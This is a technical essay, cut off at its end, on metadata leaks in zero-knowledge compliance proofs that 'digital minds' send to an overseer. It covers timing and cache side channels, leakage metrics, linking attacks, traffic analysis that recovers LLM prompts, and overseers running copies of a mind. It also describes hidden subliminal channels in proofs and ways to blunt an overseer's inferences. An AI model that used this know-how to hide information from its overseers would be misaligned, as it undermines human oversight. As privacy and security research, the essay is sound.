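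Zellic suspects that the underlying software library, Arkworks, may not run in constant time in general. It also notes that the variation may be unusually large for this kind of proof because of how the circuit treats dummy payments. If a regime sends dummy proofs when a mind is idle, and a dummy takes 2 percent less time than a real proof, an overseer who can time the prover may be able to tell them apart.

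Penumbra's developers acknowledged the finding but placed it outside their threat model, the list of attacks that a system is meant to withstand. That choice is easier to defend for a wallet than for a compliance regime. People usually make payments at times nobody else can predict, so an observer does not know when proving began. Zellic sees the main risk in software that starts proving predictably in response to network traffic. A digital mind that has to prove compliance on request, or at the end of every episode, would often start proving at times an observer could predict.

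To run this check, the designer picks pairs of episodes with the same statement and length but different contents, and proves each episode a few hundred times. The runs should alternate between the two episodes, because a processor that slows down as it warms up could otherwise create a difference unrelated to the secret. The pairs should include the distinctions that matter most, such as an idle episode and a busy one. A clear difference reveals a leak, but finding none in a few pairs does not rule out leaks in others.

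#### Software around the prover

The programs that pass messages to and from the prover also need testing. *PING and REJECT* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2019) explains the two attacks that exposed Zcash payees, neither of which involved the proofs.

A Zcash client tried to decrypt every new private transaction to find out whether it was the payee. If decryption succeeded, the client ran further checks that took about a millisecond. It also processed incoming messages in order, so an attacker could send it a transaction, immediately send a "ping" (a message that asks for a reply), and time the answer. A late reply meant that the client was probably the payee. On a local network, the attack identified payees with 100 percent precision. Over longer distances, its success depended on how much the network delay varied.

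In the other attack, which did not rely on timing, the attacker sent a badly formed payment to a known address. Only the payee's client could decrypt it and notice the mistake, and that client then returned an error message. Neither attack revealed the amount of a payment.

The developers already knew that one calculation with a secret key took a variable amount of time, and that an attacker on the same machine might be able to exploit this. The two attacks made it possible, at least in principle, to time the same calculation remotely. In an idealised test that ignored network delays, Tramèr and colleagues estimated that about a million timings would be enough to recover the whole key. They considered the attack probably impractical, but it meant the developers had to consider remote attackers as well as local ones.

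A compliance prover could have the same problem if it shared a queue with the software that answers the overseer's routine messages. The overseer could ask for a status report every second and use the delays to work out when the prover was busy. The designer can prevent this by running the prover separately from anything that replies to outsiders. The prover should also return the same error message whatever went wrong, because a message such as "record too long" reveals that the episode produced a long record.

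### Find out who shares the machine

Mukherjee and colleagues studied cache attacks on the hash functions that provers use to build their commitments. These attacks must run on the prover's own processor, but they give much finer detail than the total running time of a proof.

One leak comes from modular addition. To add two numbers modulo a prime p, a program adds them and then subtracts p if the result is too large. If the subtraction code runs only when needed, its arrival in the processor's cache shows that the sum was at least p. Since one of the numbers is a public constant, this reveals something about the size of the secret one. For Poseidon, a widely used hash function, the attack typically revealed one bit of each secret number and sometimes nine bits out of 31. Another hash function, Reinforced Concrete, looks up secret values in a table, and the position of the entry reveals part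 of the value. For this function, the stronger of the two attacks recovered almost half of the hashed data on average.

The damage depends on the proof system. In some designs, the prover feeds the secret data directly into the hash function. A STARK prover instead hashes values of the disguised polynomial ŵ. An attacker who recovered enough of those values in full could reconstruct ŵ and evaluate it at the points where the random term is zero, which would reveal the secret data. But the attacks in the study recover only part of each value, and the values vary so irregularly that it is hard to fill in the rest.

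Partial information is more dangerous when the secret has only a few possible values. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a proof about telephone numbers in which a single bit can separate the Falkland Islands' short numbers from Norway's longer ones. A field in a digital mind's record that says whether an episode involved medical data would be similarly exposed. Adding random padding to the field might not protect it, because the attacker still observes the positions that hold the secret.

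The attacker's program could be malicious software on the mind's own computer or another customer's program on a shared cloud server. An overseer who receives only the finished proof can't learn anything this way. Mukherjee and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack on a working system, and in some experiments they added instructions to make the leak easier to see. They think a complete attack is an engineering problem, though an expert told them that it is often cheaper to buy a ready-made tool for breaking into a computer.

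#### Constant-time code and its cost

The standard defence is constant-time code. In *SoK*, a review of the subject, Brumley (2026) sums up the traditional rule that secret data must not affect which instructions a program executes or which memory addresses it uses. In the addition example, the program would always perform the subtraction and then select the right result without branching.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that constant-time code for Poseidon was 7 to 16 percent slower. They measured only the hashing. If the rest of the prover slowed by the same proportion, the mind's daily proving time would rise from 4.8 to between 5.1 and 5.6 hours.

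Constant-time code takes the same time for different secrets of the same size, but a proof about 700 units still takes longer than a proof about 10. Hiding that difference requires padding.

A compiler can turn source code that follows the rule into machine code that breaks it. Brumley describes a Microsoft compiler that inserted a branch into carefully written code for the encryption scheme Curve25519. Implementations of the Kyber scheme contained a division, which some processors carry out faster for some numbers than for others. Intel once promoted a relaxed version of the rule that allowed secret-dependent reads as long as they stayed within one small block of the cache, but researchers later used differences within such a block to recover a private key. The designer should therefore test the compiled prover on the hardware that will run it.

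Leaks can begin in the data format. Brumley found that two major encryption libraries, OpenSSL and BoringSSL, accept private keys of variable length and leak information while loading them. If the format for a mind's records shortened small numbers to save space, reading a record into the prover could leak information before the proof began. Fixed-width fields avoid this problem.

Designers cannot count on developers to report such problems. Since 2019, OpenSSL's policy has not required a security bulletin for attacks from the same machine. Mukherjee and colleagues knew of no security audit of a zero-knowledge library that had included timing attacks in its threat model. An audit contract should therefore name timing attacks.

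None of this protects the record from whoever operates the prover. RISC Zero warns that anyone who generates a proof can see the secret data, so a commercial proving service would be able to see the record. The safest option is to generate the proof on an unshared machine controlled by the mind or by someone acting only on its behalf. If that is impossible, the mind can send its record encrypted to a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, but it must trust the manufacturer to have made the enclave secure. Mukherjee and colleagues also mention systems that combine zero-knowledge proofs with multi-party computation, in which several machines calculate jointly without revealing their data to one another.

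### Ask whether stored proofs will stay hidden

An overseer can keep today's proofs until better attacks exist, and whether this helps depends on the kind of zero knowledge. Under computational zero knowledge, real and simulated proofs may differ, but no efficient program can tell them apart as long as a certain mathematical problem remains hard. If a new algorithm or a quantum computer solves that problem, the overseer might be able to extract secrets from the entire archive. Under statistical zero knowledge, even unlimited computing power gives only a negligible advantage in telling the proofs apart, and in the perfect version it gives none. Haböck and Al Kindi prove the perfect version for the core of a STARK, assuming that the verifier chooses its questions as the protocol prescribes. A finished system also publishes commitments, which need to hide the record just as durably. A commitment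 that hides its contents even from unlimited computing power cannot also bind the prover with the same certainty, so someone with enough computing power could open it to a different record. This is usually the better risk for a permanent archive, because a forger has to succeed before the overseer relies on the proof, while someone who wants to read the archive can wait for decades. RISC Zero uses the label "quantum safe" in its discussion of forged proofs, but a system that resists forgery by quantum computers may not keep its secrets from them.

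## Measure the leakage of one proof and of many

Even a prover that passes all these checks leaks information through the timing, size limits and rule sets of its proofs. To decide which leak to close first, a designer has to measure them. Information theory has several measures of leakage, and they can rank the same two leaks in opposite orders.

### Four measures and the questions they answer

Let X be a secret, such as the rule set of a hidden episode, and let Y be whatever the overseer observes. Entropy measures how uncertain X is before any observation:

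H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible value. If all 16 rule sets are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits, and four well-chosen yes-or-no questions identify the right one. If one rule set covers half of all episodes and the other 15 share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.95 bits.

Mutual information answers the question of how much the overseer learns on average:

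I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. The result can never exceed H(X).

Mutual information is an average, so it can understate the danger of a leak that occasionally reveals everything. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) gives an example with a random 64-bit key. One leak reveals the whole key if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another leak always reveals nine bits. The mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first leak and 9 bits for the second, so the first looks slightly safer. But an attacker who gets a single guess at the key succeeds one time in eight after the first leak, and one time in 2⁵⁵ after the second.

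Min-entropy leakage, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith proposed in 2009, answers the question of how much an observation improves that single guess. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, give the formulas:

H∞(X) = −log₂ max p(x)

H∞(X | Y) = −log₂ Σ p(y) × max p(x | y)

The sum runs over all observations y, and each maximum is taken over all secrets x. The leakage is the first quantity minus the second. Each bit of leakage doubles the chance of guessing the secret correctly. In the example, the first leak is 61 bits and the second is 9 bits.

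All these numbers depend on what the overseer believed beforehand, which a designer may not know. Capacity is the largest leakage that any prior belief could produce. For min-entropy leakage it is

log₂ Σ max p(y | x),

again summing over observations and taking the maximum over secrets. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that makes this a very general ceiling. It holds even if the overseer gets several guesses or profits from a guess that is only partly right. When the secret fully determines the observation, the capacity is simply the logarithm of the number of possible observations. A designer can therefore find the ceiling by counting, without any theory of how a digital mind works.

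### The daily bit budget

In the running example, the prover rounds each size limit up to a power of two, so there are 11 possible limits, from 1 to 1,024. A day's 100 limits can reveal at most 100 × log₂ 11 ≈ 346 bits. The 100 rule-set labels can reveal at most 100 × log₂ 16 = 400 bits. If the overseer logs arrivals to the second, and no two proofs arrive in the same second, the log shows which 100 of the day's 86,400 seconds contain a proof:

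log₂ (86,400 choose 100) ≈ 1,115 bits.

The table adds the results for other levels of precision. With the coarser clocks, several proofs can share an hour or a minute.

| What the overseer logs | Ceiling for 100 proofs |
|---|---|
| Size limit, rounded up to a power of two | 346 bits |
| Exact length in units | 1,000 bits |
| Rule set | 400 bits |
| Arrival time to the hour | 82 bits |
| Arrival time to the minute | 529 bits |
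| Arrival time to the second | 1,115 bits |
| Arrival time to the millisecond | 2,112 bits |

Timing accounts for most of the leakage because a proof can arrive in any of the day's 86,400 seconds but has one of only 11 size limits and one of only 16 labels. Rounded size limits, labels and arrival times recorded to the second total 1,861 bits a day, about as much as 233 letters of plain text, or 85 kilobytes a year.

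These ceilings cover all information, and most of it may have nothing to do with the mind. A clock that counts milliseconds adds about 1,000 bits to the ceiling, but much of that could be network delay. A prover that sent its proofs at random moments would reach the timing ceiling and still reveal nothing about the episodes. Actual behaviour also tends to stay below the ceiling. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 units, the entropy of the size limits is about 281 bits a day instead of 346. The channels also overlap, since a rule set for long tasks already suggests a large size limit.

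So a designer can use the budget to find possible leaks, and a ceiling of zero proves that nothing leaks. Padding every episode to the same size, for example, would reduce the 346 bits to zero. A low ceiling above zero proves much less, because the most sensitive secrets can be very small, and whether a mind has a certain trait is at most one bit.

The budget also assumes an honest prover. *Privacy Aspects and Subliminal Channels in Zcash* (Biryukov, Feher and Vitto, 2019) shows that a maliciously modified prover could hide about 70 bits of its choosing in the random-looking parts of a valid proof, where only someone with the right key would notice them. At 100 proofs a day, that is about 7,000 bits, nearly four times the total above. The mind, or someone it trusts, should therefore be able to inspect the prover's code.

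### How weak evidence adds up

A persistent overseer can combine thousands of observations that mean almost nothing individually. Suppose that the odds of a mind having some stable trait are 1 to 10,000. Let P(y) be the probability of seeing metadata y from a mind with the trait, and Q(y) the probability of seeing it from a mind without. By Bayes' rule, each proof multiplies the odds by P(y) / Q(y). If the mind has the trait, each proof adds on average

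D = Σ P(y) × log₂ (P(y) / Q(y))

bits of evidence. Raising the odds from 1 to 10,000 to even takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and so about 13.3 / D proofs.

| Evidence per proof | Proofs until the odds are even | Time at 100 proofs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit | 133 | 1.3 days |
| 0.01 bit | 1,329 | 13 days |
| 0.001 bit | 13,288 | 133 days |
| 0.0001 bit | 132,877 | 3.6 years |

A small difference in behavior is enough to produce a D of about 0.01 bits. If minds with the trait send 30 percent of their proofs at night and minds without it send 25 percent, D is 0.009 bits. Nobody has measured D for any trait of a digital mind. The closest evidence comes from classifiers trained on encrypted AI traffic.

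The numbers in the table are averages. When D is small, the evidence accumulated by that point typically varies by about 6 bits in either direction, so some minds reach even odds much sooner than others. At even odds, the overseer would be wrong about half of the minds it singled out. Odds of 99 to 1 take another 6.6 bits. At 0.01 bit per proof, reaching those odds takes 1,992 proofs in all, or 20 days.

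Mutual information would make this leak look negligible. The entropy of such a rare trait is only 0.0015 bits, so no amount of observation can leak more than that on average. The average is tiny because nearly all minds lack the trait and lose almost nothing. A mind that has it loses 13.3 bits. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, discuss pointwise measures, which calculate the leakage for each possible observation separately. One of them is

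log max (p(x | y) / p(x)),

where the maximum runs over all secrets x. A designer who wants to protect unusual minds needs a measure of this kind.

Taylor and colleagues also prove that as the number of observations grows, the leakage approaches all the information in the secret, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. The speed depends on the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. For night shares of 25 and 30 percent, the Chernoff information is 0.0023 bits, so the overseer's chance of error eventually halves about every 440 proofs. However, no number of proofs can separate two secrets that produce exactly the same distribution of observations.

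Additional evidence can make an observer less certain. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey in which half the participants have a criminal record, and the survey switches each answer with probability 1/6 before publishing it. After one "no", an observer is 5/6 sure that the participant has no record. If a second, independently switched answer from the same participant is "yes", that probability returns to 1/2.

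#### When the calculation fails

The formula 13.3 / D assumes that the proofs are independent. A mind that works on one project for a week will send hundreds of similar proofs, which together may reveal little more than a few of them would. As a rough guide, if neighbouring proofs have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 19 proofs provide about as much evidence as one independent proof. The 13 days in the table then become more than eight months. An overseer who ignores this will be far too confident and may accuse a mind based on a single busy week.

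Dependence between proofs can also help the overseer. Suppose all minds use rule sets 3 and 9 equally often, but minds with the trait strictly alternate between them. A single proof then gives no evidence about the trait, but a short sequence reveals a lot. A designer who measures D only for single proofs would miss this leak.

The trait also has to last. If it disappears after ten days, an overseer who gains 0.001 bits per proof collects only one bit. The overseer also has to know P and Q, which requires examples of minds known to have the trait. If the mind merely changes jobs, its proofs may start to resemble those of minds with the trait, and the calculation will count this as evidence of the trait.

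Backes and Köpf (2008) point out that security against side channels often depends entirely on how much information an attacker can gather, and that a system may limit the number of measurements, for example by limiting how often it uses each key. A regime can't replace a mind's stable traits as it can a key, but it can limit the number of proofs or try to stop the overseer from knowing which proofs belong to the same mind.

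### What private payments show about linking

In the running example, every log entry includes the mind's name. A regime could omit the names, but the history of private cryptocurrencies suggests that the overseer could often still link the entries. In these systems, users move coins from a public address into a private pool and later withdraw them to another public address. The proofs hide which deposit paid for which withdrawal.

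Zcash hides the amounts of payments inside its pool, but the amounts that enter and leave are public. In *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Zcash Cryptocurrency*, Quesnelle (2018) looked for amounts that entered the pool exactly once and later left exactly once. The thesis reports 10,075 such pairs, which accounted for 31.5 percent of all coins that had ever entered the pool. In 93 percent of the pairs, the coins left within two hours. (The text of the thesis gives 96 percent, but its table shows that as the share within a day.) Matching amounts do not prove that a deposit and a withdrawal are linked. Many of the largest pairs came from mining pools, which passed their income through the private pool before paying their members.

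Biryukov and colleagues excluded the easily recognisable mining payments and repeated the search. They matched 8,954 of the remaining 107,772 withdrawals, or 8 percent. To estimate the error rate, they checked what share of the amounts that were unique in the first half of Zcash's history appeared again in the second half, and found 14.7 percent. Part of an amount was often enough for a match. The last few digits are worth less than the transaction fee, so users rarely change them. A typical ending stayed unique for two to six weeks.

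An attacker can also create such a fingerprint. The attacker donates a tiny, chosen sum to a public address so that the address's balance ends in distinctive digits, then watches for an amount with those digits to leave the pool. Biryukov and colleagues estimated that this would work about 16 percent of the time. An overseer who can send work to digital minds could similarly give one of them a task of unusual length and watch for an unnamed proof with a matching size limit.

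Making all amounts equal does not by itself prevent linking. Tornado Cash, a service for mixing coins, accepts only fixed sums, such as 1 or 10 units of a currency, so deposits of the same sum look alike. In *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) still linked between 5.1 and 12.6 percent of withdrawals to deposits, depending on the blockchain, by finding people who used the same address for both or sent money directly between their two addresses. Matching the remaining deposits with withdrawals made soon afterward added 15 to 22 percentage points, though they consider these links less certain.

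Railgun, a newer private pool, resembles a compliance regime more closely because it also runs a zero-knowledge compliance check. The check compares depositors with a blocklist, and anyone on the list can withdraw the money only to the address it came from. A failed check is public, even if the proof hides everything else. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, counted 710 such cases and used them, along with other clues, to link 17.65 percent of withdrawals to a single source each.

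The same study expresses a partial link in bits. Before the analysis, every earlier deposit is an equally likely source of a withdrawal, so the withdrawal's anonymity, measured as entropy, is log₂ of the number of earlier deposits. Huseynov and colleagues then searched for groups of deposits that added up to the withdrawn amount, gave more weight to deposits that appeared in many such groups, and recalculated the entropy. The median loss was 3.42 bits, equivalent to reducing the number of equally likely deposits by a factor of about 11.

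These studies relied partly on guesses about how people behave, but *The Anonymity Gap* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used only data that the protocols make public. For 186,356 withdrawals from Railgun and a similar system called Hinkal, it ruled out every source that was impossible given that data. The average number of possible sources fell by 40 to 59 percent, a loss of only about one bit of anonymity per user. But 1,228 withdrawals were left with a single possible source, and a designer who looked only at the average would miss them. The most useful clue was the type of coin, a public label much like the rule set on a compliance proof.

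The percentages do not apply to digital minds. A payment has two public ends to match, while a compliance proof has only one. But most users of a private pool make few transactions, and the mind in the example sends 36,500 proofs a year, which would give an observer far more chances to detect its habits.

### When the overseer chooses the questions

An overseer who can choose each predicate after seeing the last answer learns much faster than one who only watches. Suppose it wants the exact length of the 700-unit episode, which the size limit of 1,024 hides. It asks for a proof that the episode was longer than 512 units and receives it. It then asks about 768 units, and the prover cannot comply because the claim is false. Further questions about 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699 units leave only one possible length. Ten questions identify one of 1,024 lengths, and 20 can single out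 one of about a million possible records.

Every proof in this exchange is perfectly zero knowledge, but each answer can still reveal up to one bit, and refusing to answer reveals the same thing. An answer reveals a full bit only when the overseer considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. If the overseer already expects a "yes" 999 times in 1,000, the answer reveals only 0.011 bits on average. Ordinary compliance proofs therefore reveal little through their answers as long as the mind reliably obeys the rules.

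#### Fixed lists of predicates

Making the overseer submit all its questions in advance sometimes reduces leakage greatly, as Boreale and Pampaloni show in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*. In one example, a secret lies in one of N envelopes, and each of the others contains a note saying which envelope to open. Someone who can react to the note needs to open at most two envelopes, while someone who has to follow a fixed list may need to open N − 1.

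But the advantage disappears if the fixed list can be long enough. When answers contain no randomness, an overseer who asks every permitted question once learns at least as much as one who chooses each question based on earlier answers. In another example, an attacker wants to find a patient among ten anonymous hospital records, which takes 3.32 bits. Two questions, with the second depending on the first answer, yield 2.45 bits, while a fixed list of three yields 2.92. With enough questions, either kind of attacker can distinguish all secrets except those that no permitted question can tell apart.

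The content of the list therefore matters more than the order of the questions. If the list contains k yes-or-no predicates, the answers about one episode can reveal at most k bits, whatever order the overseer asks them in. If all the predicates are rules that a law-abiding mind always satisfies, the answers reveal almost nothing. The list should also be short enough for people to examine. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that when a compact formula describes a very large set of possible questions, it is NP-hard to decide whether any of them reveals anything. No known efficient method works in all cases, so an authority can't admit every predicate of some general form and expect software to screen out the dangerous ones.

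#### Query budgets

An authority may still want to ask new questions, for example after an accident, and could be allowed a limited number of them. With b yes-or-no questions, it can improve its chance of guessing a secret by a factor of at most 2^b. After ten questions, its chance of guessing a secret of 64 random bits would still be at most 1 in 2^54. But a limit cannot protect a secret as small as whether the mind has a particular trait, because a single question can reveal it.

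*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) implements a leakage budget for a related problem. Services that run language models often store their work on the beginnings of earlier prompts, so a prompt that starts the same way gets a faster reply. An attacker can guess how another customer's prompt continues, send the guess and time the reply. Each attempt reveals at most a few bits, so recovering a long secret takes many different guesses about the same beginning. Mirage counts these guesses and, once they exceed a limit, delays the replies so that right and wrong guesses take equally long.

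Two of Mirage's design choices would suit a compliance regime. Mirage attaches the count to the sensitive text rather than to the customer, so opening more accounts does not help an attacker. A mind's budget should likewise cover all overseers together, since they could share their answers. Mirage also stores the count separately from the cache, so an attacker cannot reset it by flooding the service with other requests.

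The count in Mirage fades with time, which makes sense for a busy service but would help an overseer who can wait for years. A budget of ten questions that renewed every day would allow 3,650 questions a year. For stable traits, the budget should never renew. Yan and Zhang also do not claim to hide what the attacker learns before reaching the limit.

#### Noise and differential privacy

A different reply is to blur the answers. Differential privacy, the standard guarantee for this, limits how much any one piece of data can affect what an observer sees. A randomised procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible outputs,

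Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, a single output can change the odds by at most 10.5 percent. Alvim and colleagues prove that the guarantee also limits min-entropy leakage, but note that the output becomes practically useless when ε is close to 0.

Repetition weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. If each of the mind's proofs had ε = 0.1 with respect to a stable trait, 93 proofs, less than a day's worth, could in the worst case raise the odds from 1 in 10,000 to even.

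Differential privacy under continual observation was designed for statistics that are published repeatedly. To publish a running total every day for a year, the standard method adds noise to the totals for single days and for blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 days. It then adds up at most eight of these noisy totals to get each running total. Each event affects only nine noisy numbers, instead of up to 365 running totals, so the method needs much less noise. But it usually protects only single events. It could hide whether a particular episode took place, but a trait that influences every episode would still show, and hiding that trait takes far more noise.

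In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an implementation can lose the protection. The first is a leak through running time. They trained a model with a guarantee of ε = 0.1 and tried to tell from the running time alone whether the training data had included a certain entry. They detected the entry in 29 percent of the cases where it was present, with false alarms in only 0.2 percent of the cases where it was absent. Without the leak, the guarantee would have limited detection to about 0.22 percent at that false-alarm rate. The second is that an attacker can make the system answer the same question repeatedly with fresh noise, then average the answers to remove the noise. An overseer could do this too by rejecting valid proofs, so the prover would have to store each noisy answer and reuse it.

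A more basic problem with noise is that compliance rules have to hold exactly. The simplest way to blur a yes-or-no answer is to reverse it with a certain probability. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) uses the capacity defined above to measure schemes like this, in which each participant adds noise before reporting. If the prover reverses one answer in six, the capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.74, but a fully compliant mind appears to break a rule about 17 times a day. At ε = 0.1, the prover has to reverse 47.5 percent of answers, which cuts the capacity to 0.07 bits but leaves the overseer barely able to tell whether the mind obeyed.

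A sound proof system also cannot certify a reversed answer as true. The prover could only show that it had added the noise correctly, and the overseer would still not know whether the mind had obeyed the rule in that episode. Noise is more useful for the metadata, which doesn't have to be exact. A prover can delay a finished proof by a random time or send a random number of dummy proofs, and every rule it proves still holds without exception.

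## Estimate what the pattern says about a mental life

Nobody knows how much of the daily ceiling of 1,861 bits concerns the mind itself. The closest measurements come from researchers who recorded the encrypted traffic of today's AI systems and tried to work out what the systems were doing.

### What observers can tell from encrypted AI traffic

Most AI services send an answer while the model is still writing it, in packets that hold one or a few tokens each. The packets are encrypted, but someone watching the network can still record the size and time of each one.

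Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models a hundred times and recorded the traffic. They trained a classifier on features of these 60,000 recordings, such as packet sizes and pauses. It identified the right model in 97.7 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as a maths problem or a request for computer code, with 76.7 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 67.4 percent when the test used only the models' replies to prompts that the classifier had never seen.

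The same study recorded 2,838 runs of teams of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out work, sharing a task. The classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, such as bargaining or contract analysis, with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information and left only the timing, accuracy was still between 54 and 59 percent. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could identify the task in 66.5 to 78 percent of cases.

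Someone spying on a network would more likely be looking for one sensitive subject among thousands of harmless ones. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent each one 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the attack could catch a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms on 17 of the models. On eight of those 17, it could catch half.

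The projections rest on a fairly small test. For four models, precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) falls from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the attack tries to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among 2,343 background questions, a fifth of the total, would produce exactly this figure. So a perfect score probably means only that a couple of thousand harmless questions raised no alarm. An error rate too low to show up in such a test could still produce more false alarms than correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

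The attack worked poorly on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and its lighter version, Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Its precision on these models was at most 0.4 percent, even when it tried to catch only one target in 20. The Gemini models sent about 55 tokens per packet, which gives an observer much less information. But Nova Pro and Phi-3.5 sent about one token at a time, so grouping tokens into packets cannot fully explain the result. Microsoft says several providers have since added defences.

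#### Recovering the words

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the conversation itself. Their attacker first uses the victim's application as an ordinary customer and stores each conversation with its traffic. The NetEcho system then looks up stored conversations whose traffic resembles the victim's. A language model writes a likely answer whose token lengths match those the attacker observed, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guessed question to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the better guesses.

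NetEcho recovered on average about 70 percent of the information in a conversation on medical and legal applications, partly because the conversations were so alike. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the medical questions in the attacker's collection already had a similarity of 0.60 to the victim's, and the attack raised this to between 0.64 and 0.70. The legal questions varied more, and the attack raised their similarity from 0.31 to between 0.44 and 0.47.

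#### Recognising what agents do

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a tool that analyses the traffic between agents and their users. It distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1 percent accuracy and 50 agents with 86.7 percent accuracy.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report less impressive results in *ANT*, but their purpose is closer to that of a compliance regime. They wanted to find out whether an organisation could audit its AI agents without reading private content. They recorded 3,114 runs and tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on them. The methods matched 43.1 to 72.7 percent of runs to the correct scenario out of five. They also sorted individual steps into 47 groups, with 35.5 to 46.2 percent accuracy. Answering "search" every time would have scored 25 percent on the steps.

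All 13 methods exceeded 90 percent accuracy at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so a program that labeled every run harmless would also have exceeded 90 percent. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs.

### What carries over to a log of proofs

An average episode in the running example has 10,000 tokens and produces one proof. Someone watching a streamed answer of that length would see anywhere from about 180 packets, at Gemini Flash's 55 tokens per packet, to 10,000 packets, at one token per packet. The table shows how much accuracy observers lose when they see less detail.

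| What the observer wants to know | Accuracy with a detailed view | Accuracy with a coarser view | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt, out of six (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 67.4%, from the sizes and timing of reply packets | 37.1%, from the total volume of the reply | 16.7% |
| Model, out of ten (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 86.9%, from the sizes of packet bursts | 23.1%, from the total volume of the reply | 10% |
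| Medical topic, out of ten (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) | 92.0%, from the length of every token | 73.0%, from the length of small token groups | 10% |

The total volume of a reply is the closest match to the size limit on a compliance proof, although a limit rounded up to a power of two is coarser still. Measured as min-entropy leakage, the total reveals at least 1.2 bits about the kind of prompt, and the detailed view reveals at least 2.0. So an observer who sees only the total may still keep more than half of the advantage in the simple task of identifying the kind of prompt. The total is much less useful for identifying the model.

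A single total, such as response time, can reveal a great deal to an observer who knows the options. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) studied language models that classify a text and explain their verdict. Explanations tend to be longer for some verdicts than for others, and so take longer to write. The researchers timed whole responses over the internet and correctly inferred the verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4o 74.7 percent of the time.

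A digital mind could have the same problem. Suppose a rule set applies only to screening job applications, and the mind needs about 200 units to reject an applicant but 100 to accept one. The size limits would be 256 and 128, so the overseer could tell from the limit which decision the mind had made. If acceptances took 150 units instead, both limits would be 256 and the overseer couldn't tell the decisions apart, unless it could also time the prover.

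The classifiers in these studies also had an easier task because they had to choose from a fixed list of answers. When Pouryousef and colleagues increased the list from five models to 20, accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 92.2 percent, but nobody could write a complete list of what a mind might think about.

The traffic studies mostly judged one exchange at a time, while a persistent overseer can link years of entries to the same mind. McDonald and Bar Or expect that watching the same user repeatedly would make their attack more reliable, but they did not test this.

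### How copies could supply the missing examples

All the attacks above depend on labelled examples, which are recordings whose true content the attacker knows. An overseer of humans can never collect enough of these, because nobody can make a person relive the same afternoon a thousand times with small variations. Anyone who holds a copy of a digital mind could do this with the copy. An overseer could choose tasks for it, run the episodes through the same prover, and label the resulting log entries. This would provide the two probability distributions needed to weigh weak evidence over many proofs.

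Suppose 5 percent of the mind's episodes concern a dispute with its employer. The overseer runs the copy and finds that 60 percent of these episodes exceed 256 units, compared with 5 percent of all others. When a proof arrives with a size limit of 512 or 1,024, the probability that the episode was about the dispute rises from 5 to 39 percent. The overseer can't be sure, but it now has a short list of suspicious episodes.

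The overseer could also use a copy the way NetEcho uses the application under attack. If the overseer has a theory about what the mind did at 02:10, it can have the copy do the same thing and see whether this takes about 700 units.

The overseer might not need a copy of the particular mind. The attackers in *NETECHO* and *Time Will Tell* learned what they needed as ordinary customers of a public service. If thousands of digital minds start from the same original, any one of them could provide rough examples for the others.

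It is unclear how long such examples would stay useful, since a mind that learns from experience would gradually become different from its copy. Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier could nearly always distinguish two models built on the same base, one of which had received further training in science, so examples from one may not fit the other. When they trained a classifier on agents that talked directly to one another and tested it on agents that worked through a central planner, or the reverse, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent. Changing the randomness of a model's answers also reduced accuracy, from 93.2 percent to as low as 75.

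Copies are a larger problem than metadata leaks. A copy contains the mind's memories up to the moment of copying, and whoever holds it may be able to question or inspect it directly. The log would then add only what happened afterwards. If the copy is itself a mind, running it thousands of times to produce training data could also be a worse wrong than reading the log. A regime should therefore forbid the overseer from holding or running copies, including backups and close relatives of the mind.

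A designer can collect examples without any copies if the mind agrees to label its own episodes. At 100 episodes a day, a month would yield 3,000. The designer would reduce each episode to the entry the overseer would see, train a classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest. The labels should stay with the mind or someone acting for it, because they are the information an overseer would want.

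### Six inferences, from easiest to hardest

The evidence is much stronger for some inferences than for others.
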